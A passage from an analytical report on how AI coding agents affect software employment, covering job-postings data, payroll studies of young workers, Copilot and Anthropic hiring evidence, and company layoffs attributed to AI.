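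A sudden effect from agents could also have gone unnoticed. If agents had cut the annual growth rate of coder employment by a further 6 percentage points during the last three months of the data, employment would have ended 1.5 per cent lower, a difference of fewer than 90,000 jobs. Monthly figures vary by more than that. CompTIA, a trade association, calculated from government data that employment in tech occupations rose by 260,000 in April 2026, CIO Dive reports. It put unemployment among tech workers at 3.5 per cent that month, compared with 4.3 per cent nationally.

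Job postings are the best evidence for the period when agents spread, though they measure recruitment rather than employment. FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States* is an index set to 100 on 1 February 2020, just before the pandemic.

| Date | Software postings index |
|---|---|
| 7 February 2025 | 66.0 |
| 5 December 2025 | 67.4 |
| 27 February 2026 | 71.0 |
| 1 May 2026 | 72.1 |

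Software job postings have partly recovered while coding agents have spread, but they are still far below their early 2020 level. By contrast, total American job postings were 4.4 per cent above their early 2020 level in January 2026, according to Indeed's research arm, Indeed Hiring Lab (2026).

In July 2026, Indeed reported that software job postings had risen by almost 15 per cent since Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, though they remained about 27.5 per cent below the pre-pandemic level. American postings overall fell by 7 per cent over the same period, so software's share of them rose by about a quarter. These figures come from *AI工具后软件开发岗位反弹 招聘增近15%* (2026), a summary by the Chinese financial site 中财网. The starting date makes the recovery look larger, because postings were falling quickly that month. Measured from 7 February, the rise is about 10 per cent. Indeed also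 cautioned against crediting Claude Code with all of the growth.

Even so, a 10 per cent rise is the opposite of what forecasts of rapid displacement would suggest. It fits Bessen's argument that cheaper software creates more work for developers, but it could also be a rebound from an unusually deep slump. Software's share of postings rose in Canada, Britain and Australia too, so American tax law can't be the whole explanation.

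The recovery may already have slowed. Rachitsky (2026), in *State of the tech job market*, combined data on openings at more than 9,000 tech companies worldwide with American hiring records, and concluded in November that demand for engineers had stalled. The tech job market was still growing fast, but mostly outside software. Poleg's chart, *Software development job postings vs. all jobs*, ends in mid-August, when software postings were still much weaker than postings overall.

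Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports that senior and AI-related jobs led the recovery in postings, which did little to help people looking for their first software job.

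## Whether AI is closing entry-level software jobs

Firms could keep their experienced engineers but stop hiring beginners, an outcome between Amodei's forecast and Narayanan and Kapoor's reassurance. The total number of developers could then hold steady for years while new graduates look for work elsewhere.

The usual explanation depends on the difference between codified and tacit knowledge. Codified knowledge is what people have written down, such as the rules of a programming language or the rates of Norwegian sales tax. Universities teach it, and language models learn it from text. Tacit knowledge comes from practice. An engineer who has worked on an online shop for ten years knows which part of the checkout breaks whenever somebody edits it, even if nobody wrote that down. New graduates have plenty of codified knowledge but very little tacit knowledge, so AI can also supply most of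 what they offer an employer. Experienced engineers can let AI write the code and use their tacit knowledge to judge it.

In experiments, AI usually speeds up beginners more than experts, which should make beginners better value for money. Raymond and Dillon, economists who studied Copilot adoption at large firms, suggest why employers might still hire fewer of them. Junior coding jobs consist largely of separate tasks that a manager can easily specify, hand over and check, which also makes the tasks easy to give to AI. Experienced engineers write code as part of designing systems and coordinating teams, so AI can't take over their coding as easily.

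### Payroll records by age

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study first released in August 2025 and revised a year later. It uses records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. The main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The study sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, and tracks employment in each group by age.

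They found no sign of widespread displacement. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed ones. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed occupations grew by about 10 per cent.

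The gap widened from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent a year later, a slower increase than the headlines suggest. Both figures come from a simple comparison that does not adjust for changes at each firm. The 2025 versions of the study reported relative declines of 13 and then 16 per cent from a statistical model that did adjust for them, so those figures are not directly comparable with the 19 per cent.

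The missing jobs are a small share of the whole labour market. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57 per cent of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. If AI caused the entire gap and nobody affected found other work, the loss would be at most 1.2 per cent of the jobs in the sample.

Young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI fell behind because their hiring rate dropped further than that of other young workers. Dismissals and resignations can't explain the gap. Since 2022, workers of all ages have become less likely to leave their employers, and among the young this decline has been at least as large in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed.

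Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of conversations with Claude to test whether automation use and complementary use have different effects. Employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 was about 10 points lower in occupations with one standard deviation more automation use. The difference shrank with each older age group and was close to zero by age 41. Complementary use was associated with slightly faster employment growth among workers over 40. The automation result held when they used Claude records from September 2025 to April 2026, when agents were spreading.

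Their direct test of the codified-knowledge explanation was less successful. Entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on formally taught knowledge, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant after they adjusted for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation. Experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, and that result held after the same adjustment.

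### Software developers by age

The study's most quoted figure is for software developers. Employment of developers aged 22 to 25 fell by 20 per cent between October 2022 and July 2025, according to a summary of the 2025 version by Sivan, who writes a newsletter on AI. This figure isn't comparable with the 19 per cent gap for all exposed occupations, because it measures the fall since 2022, while the gap is relative to other young workers. The period also starts close to the peak of the pandemic hiring boom and ends before most developers used agents.

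The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* (2026) now updates the age breakdown every month. It also tracks home health aides, whose work AI barely affects. The youngest aides have gained more jobs than any other age group in that occupation.

Pay has moved much less than employment. After ChatGPT appeared, pay grew somewhat faster for software developers aged 22 to 25 than for older developers, though the difference had narrowed by 2026. The faster growth may only mean that firms hired fewer low-paid beginners. The ADP figures also leave out bonuses and shares, which matter a great deal in software.

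When Brynjolfsson and colleagues removed all computer occupations from the sample, the gap between exposed and less exposed young workers hardly changed, and removing technology firms shrank it only slightly. A slump confined to the technology industry, or the 2022 change in the tax treatment of software, therefore can't explain the whole pattern. For the same reason, the headline figure is weak evidence about coding in particular.

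### How much of the gap AI caused

The Stanford paper doesn't claim to have measured the effect of AI, and it lists three of its own weaknesses, the most serious of which concerns education. It compares employment growth between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, then repeats the comparison while holding other features of the occupations constant. The table gives the difference in growth, in percentage points, for workers aged 22 to 25. The two columns use different sets of firms.

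| Held constant | Firms observed since 2018 | Firms observed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Amount of remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts the gap by half or more, and neither figure in the last row is statistically distinguishable from zero. One interpretation is that something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, has hurt young graduates. Another, from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, is that if AI replaces exactly what universities teach, an occupation's share of graduates partly measures how easily AI can do the work, so holding that share constant hides some of AI's effect. These explanations are hard to separate with the data because no occupation in the least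 exposed fifth has more than 35 per cent graduates. However, the gap also appears in jobs that few graduates do, where it extends to workers up to the age of 30.

The second weakness is that exposed occupations were already on a different path before ChatGPT. Employment of young people in them boomed during the pandemic, when office work could continue from home, and then fell back. A 2026 study by Frank and colleagues found that AI-exposed jobs had begun to deteriorate before ChatGPT's release. The Stanford researchers reply that young workers' employment in exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed, has fallen about 30 points since mid-2020, and that only the first 13 points reversed the pandemic boom. That reversal was complete by November 2022, and the decline continued for more than three years afterward. This is a good answer to the claim that employment was only returning to normal,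 but it doesn't rule out another lasting change that began around the same time.

Remote work may be one cause of the decline in junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring weakened considerably once they controlled for how much of a job people do from home. Beginners learn a lot from colleagues sitting nearby, so firms whose staff work from home may prefer people who need less teaching. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied this method as closely as they could to the ADP payroll records and still found that AI exposure predicted a falling junior share of new hires. They suspect that the difference comes from the data, since Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings. Neither analysis can show what caused the decline.

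Another objection is that all employers have slowed their hiring, which hurts people who haven't started work yet and can look like AI replacing graduates. Rodgers and Kassens make this case for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Suppose firms employ 1,000 programmers aged 22 to 25, hiring 250 graduates at 22 each year as 250 others turn 26. If every employer cuts hiring by a fifth, the group shrinks to 800 in four years. Warehouse workers who start at 18 are already employed when they turn 22, so the same cut wouldn't reduce their numbers in that age group for four years. The Stanford researchers found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, where starting age matters much less.

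Their answer on interest rates is weaker than it appears. AI-exposed occupations are, on average, less sensitive to interest rates than others, and allowing for this barely changes the result. But their measure of sensitivity comes from the effects of rate changes before 2020, which fell mostly on industries that make goods. They acknowledge it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work.

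The third weakness is that the gap is much smaller in national data. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, young workers' employment growth between 2022 and 2024 was 2 percentage points lower in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. In the ADP records, it was 13 points lower. The two sources give similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points, and nearly all the disagreement comes from education, health and public administration. The survey's 2024 estimates also use a new method of counting immigrants, which makes comparisons with earlier years unreliable. The ADP result is therefore more believable for the industries that employ most coders than for the whole economy.

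The size of the decline also depends on how the data are processed. About 30 per cent of workers in the ADP records have no job title, so the Stanford researchers filled in missing occupations from each person's other records. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth fell by 12 per cent with this step and 8 per cent without it, so a third of the larger fall depends on the treatment of missing data. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers' own summary, adds that the estimates that adjust for changes in each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to such choices.

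Tucker, an economist at the Census Bureau, used government administrative records and also found fewer people entering early-career jobs in industries exposed to AI. Anthropic's economists reported in March 2026 that unemployment hadn't risen in the most exposed occupations, but they saw tentative signs of slower hiring of workers aged 22 to 25, according to TechInformed. None of these studies had data on which firms actually used AI.

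### Copilot and the contract calendar

Raymond and Dillon tracked Copilot purchases and hiring at the 5,414 firms described earlier, which reviewed their GitHub contracts on dates set before Copilot existed. A year after its scheduled review, a firm was about 20 percentage points more likely to have bought Copilot than a firm still waiting for its review, and it was hiring 7.6 per cent fewer technical workers a month.

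The review changed the Copilot decision at about 20 of every 100 firms. The other 80 would have bought it by then anyway, or hadn't bought it even after the review. If a review affects hiring only by leading firms to buy Copilot, those 20 firms must account for the entire drop, so their hiring must have fallen by about five times the average drop across all firms. Raymond and Dillon's exact calculation gives a drop of 34 per cent for monthly hiring and 29 per cent, the headline figure, for quarterly hiring.

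The 29 per cent estimate therefore applies only to firms that bought Copilot because a review made it easier. Firms that bought it without waiting were larger and had a higher share of technical staff. They may have used the tool differently, and the review dates provide no evidence about them. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval that runs from a 61 per cent fall in hiring to a 9 per cent rise. The 7.6 per cent drop after a review is statistically significant, though not by a wide margin.

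The effect on beginners is clearer. Raymond and Dillon had an AI model read descriptions of jobs people started before Copilot's launch and estimate how much of each job was writing, testing or explaining code. The share was highest for software engineers, at 47 per cent, and lowest for design engineers, at 5 per cent. Hiring fell in junior jobs that involved a lot of coding. Among the firms that bought Copilot because of a review, hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40 per cent. There was no detectable fall in hiring of experienced software engineers, although the estimate is too rough to rule out a moderate one.

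Hiring for other junior technical jobs held up. Before Copilot, 72 per cent of junior technical hires went into coding-heavy roles such as software and data engineering. The estimates imply that Copilot reduced this to 52 per cent, with the rest going into areas such as infrastructure and cybersecurity.

Firms also became choosier about experienced software engineers. After a review, the people they hired were about 1.3 years further past their first degree, and the share with a master's degree or doctorate was 4.7 percentage points higher. Firms hired about 13 per cent fewer experienced engineers from outside, but the number promoted or transferred internally did not detectably change.

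Raymond and Dillon ruled out several other explanations. Contract reviews before Copilot's launch had no effect on hiring, so the later drop wasn't caused by reviews coinciding with annual budgets, when firms reset their hiring targets. Reviews also didn't reduce the hiring of accountants, as a general freeze on office jobs would have. Firms advertised 14 per cent fewer technical positions but took no longer to fill them, so they weren't just struggling to find candidates. Raymond and Dillon found no sign that adopting firms moved their hiring to India, though that estimate is very imprecise.

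They also asked how much of the slump in technical hiring Copilot could explain. The answer depends on which firms the estimated effect applies to. Hiring across all the firms in the sample fell from 55.3 people per firm each quarter in 2022 to 39.2 in 2024, which is, by coincidence, also a 29 per cent drop.

| Assumption | Hires lost per firm each quarter | Share of the slump |
|---|---|---|
| The average effect of a review applies to every firm | 1.7 | 10% |
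| The larger effect applies only to buyers whose decision depended on a review | 3.0 | 19% |
| The larger effect applies to every firm that bought Copilot | 8.1 | 51% |

The last row assumes that early enthusiasts responded as the other buyers did, which the method can't test. Even on that assumption, half the slump came from something else, such as higher interest rates or the end of pandemic over-hiring. Raymond and Dillon warn that studies comparing occupations by AI exposure, including the Stanford study, may therefore attribute to AI a slump that hit particular occupations for other reasons.

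Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot. The data end in June 2025, before Anthropic offered its enterprise version of Claude Code. Raymond and Dillon think agents could reduce junior hiring further, or begin to reduce senior hiring. They also think firms may have cut hiring because they expected more from AI than it delivered.

### Hiring inside Anthropic

The most detailed account of hiring at a company that uses agents heavily comes from Anthropic, which makes such agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's employment records, logs of AI use and interviews with 17 employees. Juniors fell from 27 per cent of technical hires in early 2025 to 9 per cent in 2026, and from 21 to 14 per cent of technical staff, according to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026). The company tripled in size over about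 the same period.

These are shares, so they don't show that Anthropic employs fewer beginners. If its technical staff had grown from 1,000 to 3,000, the number of juniors would have doubled from 210 to 420. Similarly, a fall in the junior share of hires from 27 per cent to 9 per cent would leave the number of juniors hired unchanged if total technical hiring had tripled. Some juniors will also have been promoted, which lowers the junior share of staff without closing any jobs.

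The timing suggests that agents played a part. Advertisements for junior positions fell particularly sharply after December 2025, soon after Anthropic released Opus 4.5. According to 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese summary of the study, about a third of managers in machine learning and a fifth of those in software engineering said in an internal survey in April 2026 that they had reduced hiring because of AI. The number of junior staff also grew more slowly in roles where employees used Claude for more complex work.

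By August 2026, the agents that Anthropic employees directed were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. 爱范儿's *看完Anthropic内部工作报告，真替应届生捏把汗* (2026) explains that three agents working side by side for one hour count as three hours, so six times the hours doesn't mean six times the output. Engineers submitted about five times as many commits each as in December 2025, but commits overstate finished work.

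PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026) reports that agents spent about 80 per cent of their time in these sessions waiting for a person to respond, although Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, describes the 80 per cent as the share of delays that came from waiting for people. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. The share of employees' time spent managing agents rose from 10 to 22 per cent.

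This looks like the review bottleneck that Chen and Stratton found at other firms, and it helps explain why a company short of human attention would hire fewer juniors. Reading an agent's work quickly and spotting mistakes takes experience. Anthropic's hiring managers now give more weight to independence and judgement, and less to technical knowledge and the ability to carry out tasks. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the researchers don't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs far less than an idle engineer, so the waiting may not be worth fixing.

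Anthropic has a financial interest in these findings. It sells the agents and was preparing to sell shares to the public when it published the study, so evidence that Claude does the work of junior engineers could encourage both customers and investors. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relays a Guardian article in which outside researchers questioned the motives behind the study and its framing.

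The study's design is also a problem. To measure the effect on output, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had started using agents with 74 who hadn't. The adopters went on to add far more code, and their coworkers deleted or reversed the agents' code no more often than code that people wrote. But the engineers didn't adopt agents at random, as the researchers acknowledge, and some may have started just as they took on more coding. The study has no comparison group for junior hiring. A fast-growing, famous and well-paying AI company can attract as many experienced engineers as it wants, and might have hired fewer beginners even without agents.

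### Where experienced engineers would come from

Most experienced engineers learned the job at an employer's expense. If judgement comes from practice, as Gan suggests, a cut in junior hiring eventually reduces the number of people who can supervise agents, though the delay could be long. If an industry has long hired 60 beginners a year, who spend five years as juniors and 25 as seniors, and it cuts hiring by 40 per cent to 36 a year, the number of seniors starts to fall only after five years.

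| Years after the cut | Juniors | Seniors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1,500 |
| 5 | 180 | 1,500 |
| 10 | 180 | 1,380 |
| 15 | 180 | 1,260 |
| 30 | 180 | 900 |

Employers notice nothing for five years, because the juniors they hired before the cut are still gaining experience. After ten years there are 8 per cent fewer seniors. Whether that is a shortage depends on how much work remains for them. If AI lets each senior do 10 per cent more by then and the amount of work stays the same, there are still enough. If the need for seniors grows by 2 per cent a year, as it might if Bessen is right about demand for software, employers will want about 1,830 seniors by then and find 1,380. If Amodei is right that AI will soon match experienced engineers too, employers won't need the missing seniors.

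No single firm has much reason to prevent a shortage of trained workers. Economists have understood why since Gary Becker's work in the 1960s. A firm that teaches general skills can lose the trainee to a rival that paid nothing for the training, so trainees usually pay for it by accepting low wages while they do routine work. The economist Luis Garicano calls the version of this problem that AI creates "the AI Becker problem".

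A simple example shows how AI upsets this bargain. Suppose a beginner earns $100,000, does routine coding worth $90,000 in her first year and takes up $20,000 of her colleagues' time. The firm loses $30,000 that year, but recovers it in another year and a half if she is then worth $20,000 a year more than her pay. If an agent can do the same coding for $20,000, her first-year work is worth only $20,000 to the firm. The firm then loses $100,000 and needs her to stay another five years to recover it. To keep the loss at $30,000, the firm would have to cut her starting salary to $30,000. Few graduates could afford to work for that, and a rival could still hire her away as soon as she became useful.

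AI may also change what beginners learn once they have a job. Interview Query's *Inside Anthropic* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which an engineer remarked that "more junior people don't come to me with questions as often" because they ask Claude first. The junior engineers probably get answers faster, but an experienced colleague might also have told them that they were asking the wrong question. Their experienced colleagues also now know less about what they don't understand.

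If experienced engineers became scarce, their pay would rise and employers would find it worthwhile to train beginners again. Raymond and Dillon expect that hiring might rebalance this way. But in the example above, a beginner hired at the first sign of a shortage would take five years to become a senior engineer. Anthropic has set up an early-warning system for affected jobs and a scheme to move staff between teams, but according to 腾讯科技, Anthropic's researchers concede that one company's measures can't solve the wider loss of entry-level jobs.

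Developers' pay gave no sign of a shortage up to May 2025, since it had risen slightly more slowly than pay in general.

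## What company layoffs attributed to AI show

Employers seldom announce that they have stopped hiring beginners, but they usually explain layoffs publicly, and in 2026 they increasingly gave AI as the reason. A layoff is direct evidence of displacement only if AI has taken over the laid-off workers' tasks, and companies that mention AI often mean something else.

### Four links between AI and layoffs

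Suppose a company that sells accounting software dismisses 100 of the 500 people who answer its customers' questions. It could truthfully connect the decision with AI in any of these situations:

- An AI system now answers the questions that those 100 people used to answer.
- Managers expect an AI system to answer them next year, so they cut the staff in advance.
- The company wants $10 million for AI computing and takes it from the payroll, leaving the other 400 people to answer more questions each.
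- Customers now do their accounts with AI and have stopped buying the software, so fewer questions come in.

Amodei and Shumer predict layoffs in which AI takes over the work. When a company cuts jobs because its managers expect AI to do the work later, those cuts support the forecast only if AI turns out to be as capable as the managers hoped. Otherwise the company has to hire again or get less done.

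Companies can lay off workers to pay for AI even if the AI doesn't work. These layoffs move spending from wages to chips and buildings, which creates work for other people. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Goldman's estimate that construction employment linked to data centres has risen 319,000 jobs above its normal trend since 2022. Those jobs end when the buildings are finished, and few laid-off office workers could do them.

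Lost demand is a form of displacement, because AI does for customers what the company's staff used to do. Chegg's homework service is the clearest example. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, faces the same threat from coding assistants. Stout argues that older software companies are now losing demand this way, as tools such as Claude and Codex undercut their products. Every job at such a company is at risk, including those AI can't do, but the damage is limited to companies whose products AI can replace.

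### Block, Snap and Intuit

Block, which owns the payment services Square and Cash App, announced on 26 February 2026 that it would lay off more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 employees. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, told shareholders that "intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company". Block's shares rose more than 20 per cent before the market opened the next day, according to Kurtenbach (2026).

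Dorsey cited improvements in AI models in late 2025. Coding agents did improve sharply then, and Block had built its own AI tool, Goose. But the company had been restructuring since 2024 as its share price lagged, according to Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey's Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026). Three weeks before the announcement, *Dorsey's Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (Mascarenhas and Mason, 2026) described managers warning hundreds of employees during annual reviews that they might lose their jobs. AI as Normal Technology adds that Block's workforce had more than tripled during the pandemic. It also quotes Naoko Takeda, a data scientist at Cash App who turned down a 75 per cent raise and left. She saw "very limited gains in productivity" from AI.

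Block's finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, denied that the cuts were about "bloat". Fortune (2026) reports that gross profit per employee rose from about $750,000 in 2024 to $1 million in 2025, and would reach about $2 million in 2026 if Block met its targets. Most of the 2026 increase would come simply from having fewer employees. Cutting 40 per cent of staff while earning the same gross profit raises the figure from $1 million to $1.67 million, and 20 per cent growth in gross profit brings it to $2 million. Meeting the target would show that Block could manage without those people, but not whether AI was doing their work or there had been too little work for them.

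To produce as much as before, the remaining staff would each have to produce 67 per cent more. Chen and Stratton's estimates for the firms they studied, up to March 2026, rule out a gain of more than 12 per cent in finished engineering work after agents arrived. Block may use agents better than most companies, but its cut looks more like a bet on future AI and a correction of earlier hiring.

Snap, the owner of Snapchat, laid off about 1,000 people in April, including 16 per cent of its full-time staff, and closed more than 300 vacancies. Its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, gave advances in AI as the main reason and said that AI generated 65 per cent of the company's new code. In his memo to staff, *Organizational Changes at Snap* (Spiegel, 2026), he also mentioned "pivoting towards profitable growth". Snap has lost money in every full year since its shares began trading in 2017. An activist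 investor, Irenic Capital Management, had publicly recommended eliminating about 1,000 jobs, according to *Snap cuts 1,000 jobs as Spiegel bets AI can do the work* (The Next Web, 2026), and the shares rose about 8 per cent when Snap made the cuts.

AI as Normal Technology also points out that about 150 of the job losses were in Snap's augmented reality division, across many kinds of job. If AI had been doing the work of the people laid off, the cuts should have fallen on programmers and similar staff throughout the company. The investor's demand is enough to explain the size of the layoffs, though AI may have made Spiegel more willing to accept it.

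Intuit, which makes TurboTax and QuickBooks, announced on 20 May that it would cut about 3,000 of its 18,200 jobs. Many news reports linked the cuts to its deals with Anthropic and OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sasan Goodarzi, told investors, "This was not about AI" (The Stack, *Not about AI*, 2026), and blamed excess middle management. The company wasn't short of money, since quarterly revenue had grown by 10 per cent and it had just raised its forecast for the year (Fortune, 2026).

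In July 2024, however, Intuit had presented about 1,800 layoffs as part of a reorganization around AI. Goodarzi wrote at the time that Intuit did not "do layoffs to cut costs", according to Human Resources Director's *Intuit slashes staff, signs deals with Anthropic and Open AI* (2026). It would be strange if AI had led to layoffs in 2024 but played no part in those of 2026, when it was far more capable. At least one of Intuit's two explanations is therefore an unreliable account of AI's role.

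### Later announcements

By November 2026, companies outside the technology industry were giving AI as a reason for job cuts. The consumer goods company Procter & Gamble plans to cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030, according to the *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), a monthly count of job cuts by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. The insurer Allstate is another example (24/7 Wall St., *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI*, 2026).

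Procter & Gamble's plan is more specific than Dorsey's letter because it identifies a group of workers and a date. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Challenger and the labour data company Lightcast want employers to give these details and name the work that AI changes. But the plan runs to 2030, so it mostly describes what the company expects, and automation in product supply could as easily mean factory and warehouse machinery as language models. Neither Procter & Gamble nor Dorsey's company has published evidence that AI was already doing the work.

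Meta's layoffs fit another explanation, which is that companies are cutting jobs to free up money for AI. Meta laid off 8,000 people on the day Intuit announced its cuts, and CPA Practice Advisor's *Intuit* describes Meta's layoffs as cost cutting. eWeek's *Intuit Cuts 3,000 Jobs, Putting Spotlight on Tech's AI Restructuring Wave* (2026) lists Meta, Amazon and Microsoft among companies that cut staff while spending billions on AI infrastructure. Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm, said in April that the money for jobs was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the people in them.

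The strongest company evidence that agents do people's work still comes from Anthropic, where managers said they had reduced hiring because of AI. This evidence isn't about layoffs, and Anthropic was growing quickly.

### 208,000 layoffs in three and a half years

Economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. They included a layoff only if the company announced it and named AI as the reason. American employers laid off or discharged 1.6 million people in September 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.5 Million in September* (2026), so the monthly average for AI-attributed layoffs is about 0.3 per cent of that month's total.

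The comparison is rough because the official figure covers every employer and includes people dismissed for misconduct or at the end of seasonal work. Announced cuts come mainly from large companies, whose totals may include staff abroad, and some of the cuts never happen. CME Group (2026) warns that Challenger's similar count doesn't separate layoffs planned for the near future from later ones. The Procter & Gamble plan, for example, has four years to run.

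Challenger's monthly figures also change too fast to reflect the technology's progress. The table combines totals from Blumenfeld and CME Group with AI figures from Lichtenberg and from CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026).

| 2026 | Announced job cuts | AI named as the reason | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
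| January to November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

AI-attributed cuts fell by 97 per cent between May and October, while AI agents kept getting better. A few large announcements evidently determine each month's figure. AI's share of announced cuts for the year is still far above the 4.5 per cent Stout gives for 2025, but part of the increase comes from a fall in other layoffs. If employers had announced as many cuts in total as in the first eleven months of 2025, AI's share would have been about 12 per cent.

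These counts leave out people whom employers never hired and staff who left and were not replaced. Goldman's model, which is meant to include such losses, put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in June, roughly twice the average rate of announced layoffs. At that pace, it would take 75 years to lose the 9.9 million jobs that would bring unemployment to 10 per cent. For Amodei's forecast to come true, job losses would have to accelerate enormously.

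### The New York checkbox

New York requires employers to give notice of large layoffs, usually 90 days ahead. The rule covers layoffs of at least 25 full-time employees who make up a third of a site's staff, or of at least 250 people whatever the share (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025). Since March 2025 the notice form has included a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed, and employers that tick it must name the technology.

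In the first year more than 160 companies filed notices, and none ticked the technology box. By late May 2026 one company, the coffee maker Nespresso, had ticked it, for 46 workers. The notices covered about 25,000 job losses in the state, so employers gave technology as the reason for fewer than two in every thousand. AI's share in Challenger's national count for 2026 is about a hundred times as large.

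Lawyers writing in the National Law Review suggest that either AI isn't contributing to mass layoffs in New York or companies aren't reporting it. Companies may have good reason not to report it. Sarah Rodehorst, who runs the layoff-software company Onwards HR, sees "real reputational risk" in publicly blaming AI (Onwards HR, *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI*, 2025). Citing AI on an official form could also prompt questions from regulators or dismissed workers' lawyers.

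Some companies may also have been honest in leaving the box empty. A company that cuts staff because it expects AI to do their work next year, or to save money for data centres, has no technology to name yet. It could still mention AI to shareholders. The New York figures are therefore good evidence that employers rarely claim, when a government asks, that technology has already replaced the people they are laying off. They are much weaker evidence of how AI influences managers' plans.

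### Cuts in expectation of AI

A survey of 1,006 executives around the world supports the distinction between layoffs made in anticipation of AI and layoffs made because of AI already in use. *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential* (Davenport and Srinivasan, 2026) reports that 21 per cent had made large cuts in anticipation of AI and another 39 per cent had made small or moderate ones. Only 2 per cent had made large cuts because of AI they were using. *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy* reports that a further 29 per cent were hiring fewer people in anticipation of AI.

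The survey was published in January 2026, so it mostly reflects experience from before agents became common in offices, and the 2 per cent may have grown since. Executives also had to judge their own motives, and they may have interpreted "large" differently. But vague wording can't easily explain a tenfold gap. Similarly, J. P. Gownder, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, says that nine in ten of the companies he asks about their planned AI layoffs have no tested AI system ready to take over.

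Tom's Hardware's *Executives are cutting jobs for an AI future that hasn't fully arrived* reports that 99 per cent of chief executives in a survey by the consultancy Mercer expected AI and automation to cause at least some job cuts within two years. They may be right about where AI is heading, but there is little sign so far that cutting staff has improved results. Angelo (2026) reports a survey by the research firm Gartner of 350 executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. About 80 per cent had reduced their workforce, but the reductions had no correlation with higher returns. If AI were already doing the work of the people who left, the saved wages should have begun to show in those returns.

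### Whether companies exaggerate or hide AI's role

Critics call it AI washing when a company names AI as the reason for job cuts that have other causes. Companies have a motive to do this, because crediting AI makes them seem ahead of their rivals, while blaming weak sales means admitting to a problem. AI as Normal Technology cites a survey in which 59 per cent of American hiring managers admitted emphasizing AI when they explained layoffs or hiring freezes, because people received it better than financial trouble. Narayanan and Kapoor say they found the same mismatch between the announcement and later reporting in every story of AI-driven software layoffs they examined.

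Companies may be replacing more people with AI than they admit. Public anger and the New York form both give them reasons to understate it, and Goodarzi's denial might be an example. A company can also leave vacancies unfilled without explaining why.

Companies could be hiding some layoffs caused by AI, but national data limit how many. The government's survey counts layoffs whatever reason the employer gives. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that the monthly rate of layoffs and discharges was 1 per cent in October, near its historic low. New weekly claims for unemployment benefit fell to 181,000 around the start of December, the fewest since 1969. AI could be causing thousands of unacknowledged layoffs a month within those totals, but not hundreds of thousands, unless layoffs for other reasons had fallen by nearly as much. The low totals don't rule out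 job losses through reduced hiring, which is where the Stanford and Copilot studies found them.

Low layoffs during an expansion are also weak evidence about the next recession. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman economist Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. Briggs estimates that AI could displace about 9 per cent of workers. If those losses were spread over many years, most of them might raise unemployment only slightly. If companies made most of the cuts in a single recession, unemployment could pass 10 per cent, which would take the loss of about 6 per cent of jobs.

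## Whether the effects reach beyond software

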